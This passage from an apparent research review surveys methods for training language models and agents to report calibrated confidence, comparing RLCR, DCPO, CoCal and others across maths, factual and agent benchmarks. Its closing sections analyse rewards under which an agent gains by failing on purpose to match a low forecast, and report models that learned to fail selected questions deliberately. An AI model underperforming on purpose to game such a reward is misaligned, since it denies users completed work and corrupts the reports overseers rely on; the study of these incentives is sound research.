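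They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 maths problems and scored the second confidence. On new maths problems, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.81. To test whether the choice of targets mattered, they trained versions with the two targets swapped. On three sets of questions outside mathematics, the swapped versions had a higher ECE in all six comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model had an ECE of 0.256 with swapped targets and 0.111 with the original ones. AUROC was higher with the original targets in four of the six comparisons.

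The most relevant comparison for success prediction is with a model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. The larger version was well calibrated on maths, with an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, so it had learned little more than its average success rate. Outside maths, both sizes had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61. Training a model to predict whether it will solve a problem therefore seems much harder than training it to judge an answer it has already produced.

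### Separating the answer from the confidence

RLCR uses a single reward for everything the model writes, so a good confidence estimate also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this creates a conflict when the model is overconfident. The model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more common tends to raise its average confidence, which is already too high, while training for calibration lowers it.

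The DCPO method uses two rewards. One depends on whether the answer is right and changes only how the model reasons and answers. The other depends on the stated confidence and changes only how the model chooses that number. Both rewards still adjust the same parameters.

DCPO's target for confidence is a mixture of the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular attempt. The penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and target, not the squared difference. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if a model gets a question right 60% of the time and the two parts of the mixture count equally, the target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. If the model can't tell its right attempts from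 its wrong ones, always stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, but always stating 80% gives 0.20, so the reward favours overconfidence. A model that can partly recognise its mistakes gains less from overstating its confidence.

DCPO did well on the kind of question used in training. Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems, and the model's ECE on five maths benchmarks fell from 0.435 to 0.128. RLCR's ECE was nearly as low (0.139), but it got 56.5% of the problems right, compared with 60.8% for DCPO. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

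Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, completely separated learning to answer from learning to judge the answers. Their method, CoCal, leaves ordinary training for right answers unchanged and saves the model's internal state after every attempt. A small separate network then learns from these records to predict which attempts were right. Because the records come from every stage of training, they include many early mistakes that the finished model no longer makes.

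Those early mistakes seem to be useful. Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on new attempts by the finished model. They trained both networks on maths and tested them on five sets of factual questions. The better-calibrated version of the network trained on the full history had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the corresponding version trained only on the finished model's attempts. The best AUROC was 0.73 with the full history and 0.67 without it.

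However, CoCal doesn't make the model's answer any less overconfident when a user asks how sure it is. Only someone with access to the model's internal state can read the better estimate.

### Where the studies disagree

The table shows results for models that learned to state their confidence on maths problems and were then tested on questions outside mathematics. Ni and colleagues measured the results in the two Qwen3-8B rows.

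| Method and model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Five sets outside maths | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Five factual sets | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| DCPO, Qwen3-8B | Five factual sets | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Averaged thresholds, Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
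| CALIBER, 7B | SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| CALIBER, 30B | SimpleQA | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| CALIBER, 7B | TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CALIBER, 30B | TriviaQA | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Both measures improved in every row, so these models didn't merely become more cautious. But calibration usually improved much more than discrimination, and sometimes only calibration improved. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 while its AUROC stayed at about 0.58.

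The studies disagree about DCPO. It was the best method in its developers' own experiments, which covered maths and code. Ni and colleagues used the same base model and training set, but found that it did worse than RLCR on maths and much worse on factual questions. The DCPO model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* was also poorly calibrated on harder benchmarks. Finlay and colleagues got better results with a simplified version they call DCPO, but it kept only the mixed target and left out the separate rewards, so it doesn't test the main idea.

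Studies also disagree about whether rewarding calibrated confidence lowers accuracy. Damani et al. and Finlay et al. found that RLCR lowered accuracy on maths by less than a percentage point compared with ordinary training, while Ni et al. found a loss of 9.9 points. Part of that loss comes from asking the model to state its confidence, because the ordinarily trained model's accuracy also fell from 63.8% to 60.2% when it had to do so.

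Another likely cause is the training step that divides rewards by their spread, which makes forecasts too extreme. Finlay and colleagues left this step out. Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both describe training with it, and both saw RLCR's confidence estimates collapse towards the ends of the scale. On one maths test, over 99% of the estimates fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. The division would be expected to cause this, but neither group tested whether it did.

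A much simpler method separated right from wrong factual answers at least as well as any of these. Ni and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the five factual sets, this method had an AUROC of 0.74, slightly above CoCal's 0.73 and well above RLCR's 0.67, but it was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.32. The result fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence follows output consistency on unfamiliar subjects. Training for honest confidence may mostly teach a model to estimate in one attempt how consistent its answers would be over many, and to match that estimate more closely to its actual accuracy.

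### Learning from the results of its own work

When a model writes software, a program can run tests to check whether the code works, which provides a steady supply of outcomes to train on. One commenter on Hua's post proposed adding these results to the questions used to train forecasting models. The same reward could then train a model to predict elections, court rulings and whether its own code fix will pass the tests. No published study appears to have tried this mixture, but several have trained models on the outcomes of their own work.

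In the simplest version, the model states its confidence after finishing the code. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO on programming problems, using tests to check whether its programs were correct. On new problems from LiveCodeBench, its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.39 after ordinary training, and its AUROC was 0.80 instead of 0.69. It solved 31.4% of the problems, compared with 32.0% after ordinary training. Each problem needs only one program, so this is still close to stating confidence in an answer.

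*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether it would complete household chores in the simulator ALFWorld. At every step, the model chose an action and stated the chance that it would eventually complete the chore. It made six attempts at each chore. Each step earned a reward for the final result and another, based on the Brier score, for how close the stated chance was to that result. The table gives the range over four versions of the reward.

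| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps (0 is best) | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC at the first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Much of the large fall in ECE came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts, while the untrained agent gave itself an average chance of 47.5%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents did only slightly better, if at all. Over the first three steps, a constant estimate would have scored 0.161, and all the trained agents did better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157.

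The agent learned to recognise earlier which chores it would fail, but it didn't learn to tell which of its attempts at the same chore would go wrong. Telling attempts apart would require it to detect its mistakes as it made them, whereas ranking chores requires only estimating how hard each one is for it.

The same training in a second simulator, TextWorld, gave a better result. The share of tasks completed rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, and the AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step. All attempts at a task begin from the same scene, so the agent must have been judging the action it had just chosen. The AUROC gain shrank as the task went on, and there was no gain when measured over the whole attempt.

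The TextWorld agent practised in TextWorld, so neither experiment shows whether the skill transfers to unfamiliar tasks. An agent that has learned to expect failure in ALFWorld might be much too pessimistic about tasks it usually completes.

Researchers can also train a separate predictor without changing the agent, as with CoCal. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the internal states of three small coding models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. A simple classifier took the average state at the moments when the agent acted and predicted whether the task had succeeded. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for predictions based on the probabilities of the agent's own words. The agents' internal states therefore contain information about success that training might teach the agents to report.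 But the classifier judged finished attempts, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of task.

For long tasks, it would also help to know which step is likely to be wrong, even when nobody has checked the steps. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a maths solution and rewarded it based only on the final answer. If the overall confidence is the product of the step confidences, ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, so the model can be right to doubt the answer while still being overconfident about every step. They got better results when they used the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence, which pushes the model to identify the weakest step. On individual steps, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

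Training on a model's own tasks provides a record of how often the model succeeds, which event forecasting can't. It also brings two difficulties that forecasting mostly avoids.

### Old results go out of date

The result of a model's attempt to fix a bug can change as the model improves, unlike the result of an election. Suppose a model repairs 30% of a certain kind of bug and learns to give 30% as its chance of success. If further training raises its success rate to 60%, records of its earlier attempts will teach it to underestimate itself by 30 percentage points.

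This is easy to avoid during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps making new attempts and training can use the latest ones. When Ma and colleagues trained DCPO on attempts that didn't come from the current model, its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer as well as it does because the model has to keep up with its changing success rate. The problem arises when developers later train the model for another purpose without repeating the calibration training.

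In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's confidence tracks changes in its knowledge. They used three open models with published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in the original training. They trained a small add-on that taught early checkpoints to state their confidence, then attached it to later checkpoints, which knew more. For comparison, they trained another add-on using the later checkpoints.

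Testing this on ordinary questions alone would be misleading, because a model usually gets the same questions right before and after further training. The researchers therefore also selected questions that one late checkpoint answered correctly and another answered wrongly. An add-on that relies only on how obscure a question is will give both checkpoints much the same confidence, so it will be wrong about one of them. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

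| Model | All questions: add-on from early checkpoints | All questions: add-on from late checkpoints | Changed questions: add-on from early checkpoints | Changed questions: add-on from late checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Marin 8B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

On all questions, the old add-on did nearly as well as the new one, at least for the Olmo models. But reusing an early checkpoint's confidence, without any input from the later model, also gave an AUROC of about 0.83. On the changed questions, reusing old confidence was no better than chance, while the old add-on did beat chance, so it had learned something about what a model knows at a given moment. For Olmo 3 32B, though, it did slightly worse there than a rule that ignores the question and always assigns higher confidence to the later checkpoint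 (0.71).

These results weaken the claim for CoCal that a network trained at one stage of reinforcement learning works well at other stages. Ni and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.87 at other stages, but they tested the network on whole benchmarks, where a predictor can do well without tracking changes in the model.

Fresh results also have limits. The best method in Wang and colleagues' study was training on the later checkpoints, which isn't possible until those checkpoints exist. Even that method lost most of its advantage on biomedical questions rather than general-knowledge ones, and both add-ons did poorly there. So developers might need fresh results in every subject where they want reliable confidence, and in some subjects nobody can check the answers.

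Training one add-on on several checkpoints of a model at once helped in some cases. For Marin 8B, the AUROC on the changed questions was 0.64 when the add-on was trained on a single early checkpoint and 0.81 when it was trained on several. Olmo 3 32B gained slightly (from 0.67 to 0.69), and Olmo 3 7B didn't gain. Training on the same model at different levels of knowledge may make the add-on rely more on signs that the model knows something and less on facts about particular questions.

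Forecasting training only partly avoids this difficulty. Event outcomes stay valid as the model changes, but a forecaster also learns how often its own answers are right, and that rate changes with the model.

### Predictions that change the outcome

An agent that predicts its own failure can make the prediction come true by not trying, a kind of control that a forecaster doesn't have over whether a central bank cuts interest rates.

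Some rewards would encourage an agent to fail on purpose. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing a task if it tries, and training rewards only calibration, as −(*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the agent's stated chance of success and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it honestly states 40% and tries, its average reward is −0.24. If it states 0% and deliberately fails, it gets the highest possible reward, 0, and is perfectly calibrated, but it never completes the task.

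Adding a point for success, as RLCR's reward does, makes trying better than giving up. Trying now earns 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 on average, while giving up still earns 0. But if the calibration penalty counts twice, trying earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 on average, and giving up is better again.

Tan and colleagues work out when deliberate failure earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. If success earns one point and the weight on the Brier penalty is *k*, the average reward for an honest attempt with a chance *p* of success is *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). This rises with *p* over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if *k* is at most 1. With a larger weight, deliberate failure earns more whenever *p* is below (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 50% when *k* is 2. With a logarithmic penalty, deliberate failure can earn more at any weight, because the penalty has no upper limit. In their experiments on real question sets,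 some models trained with rewards that favour deliberate failure did learn to fail selected questions on purpose.

A safe reward can still weaken the agent's incentive to try once it has predicted failure. The table shows how much more reward the agent gets for success than for failure after it has stated its chance of success.

| Stated chance of success | Calibration only | One point for success added | One point added, calibration counted twice |
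|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 40% | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

An agent rewarded only for calibration gets more reward by failing if it has stated a less than 50% chance of success. Adding one point for success means it always gets more by succeeding, but the difference is only 0.2 after it states 10%, compared with 1.4 after it states 70%. To save computing time, developers sometimes also penalize long attempts, and a difference of 0.2 may then be too small to keep the agent working on a hard task. A second point for success would raise that difference to 1.2.

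Open-ended forecasting has a mild form of the same problem, because the model chooses the answer that it then rates. Chandak and colleagues gave the extra point for right answers to discourage OpenForecaster from answering "Unknown" so often.

The ALFWorld agent showed no clear sign of giving up when its training reward weighted success and calibration equally. It completed about as many chores after training as before. But none of the live experiments in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded calibration alone, so they don't show what the agent would have done without a reward for success.

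Separating the two kinds of learning removes most of the incentive. In DCPO, the reward for confidence changes only how the model chooses the number, so it doesn't directly reinforce a failed attempt that matched a low estimate. CoCal's network doesn't influence the agent during training. With either approach, the estimates could still affect outcomes once people act on them. If a company hands every task with an estimate below 20% to a human, it won't learn whether the agent would have completed those tasks, and it can't correct estimates that are too low unless it lets the agent attempt some of them anyway.
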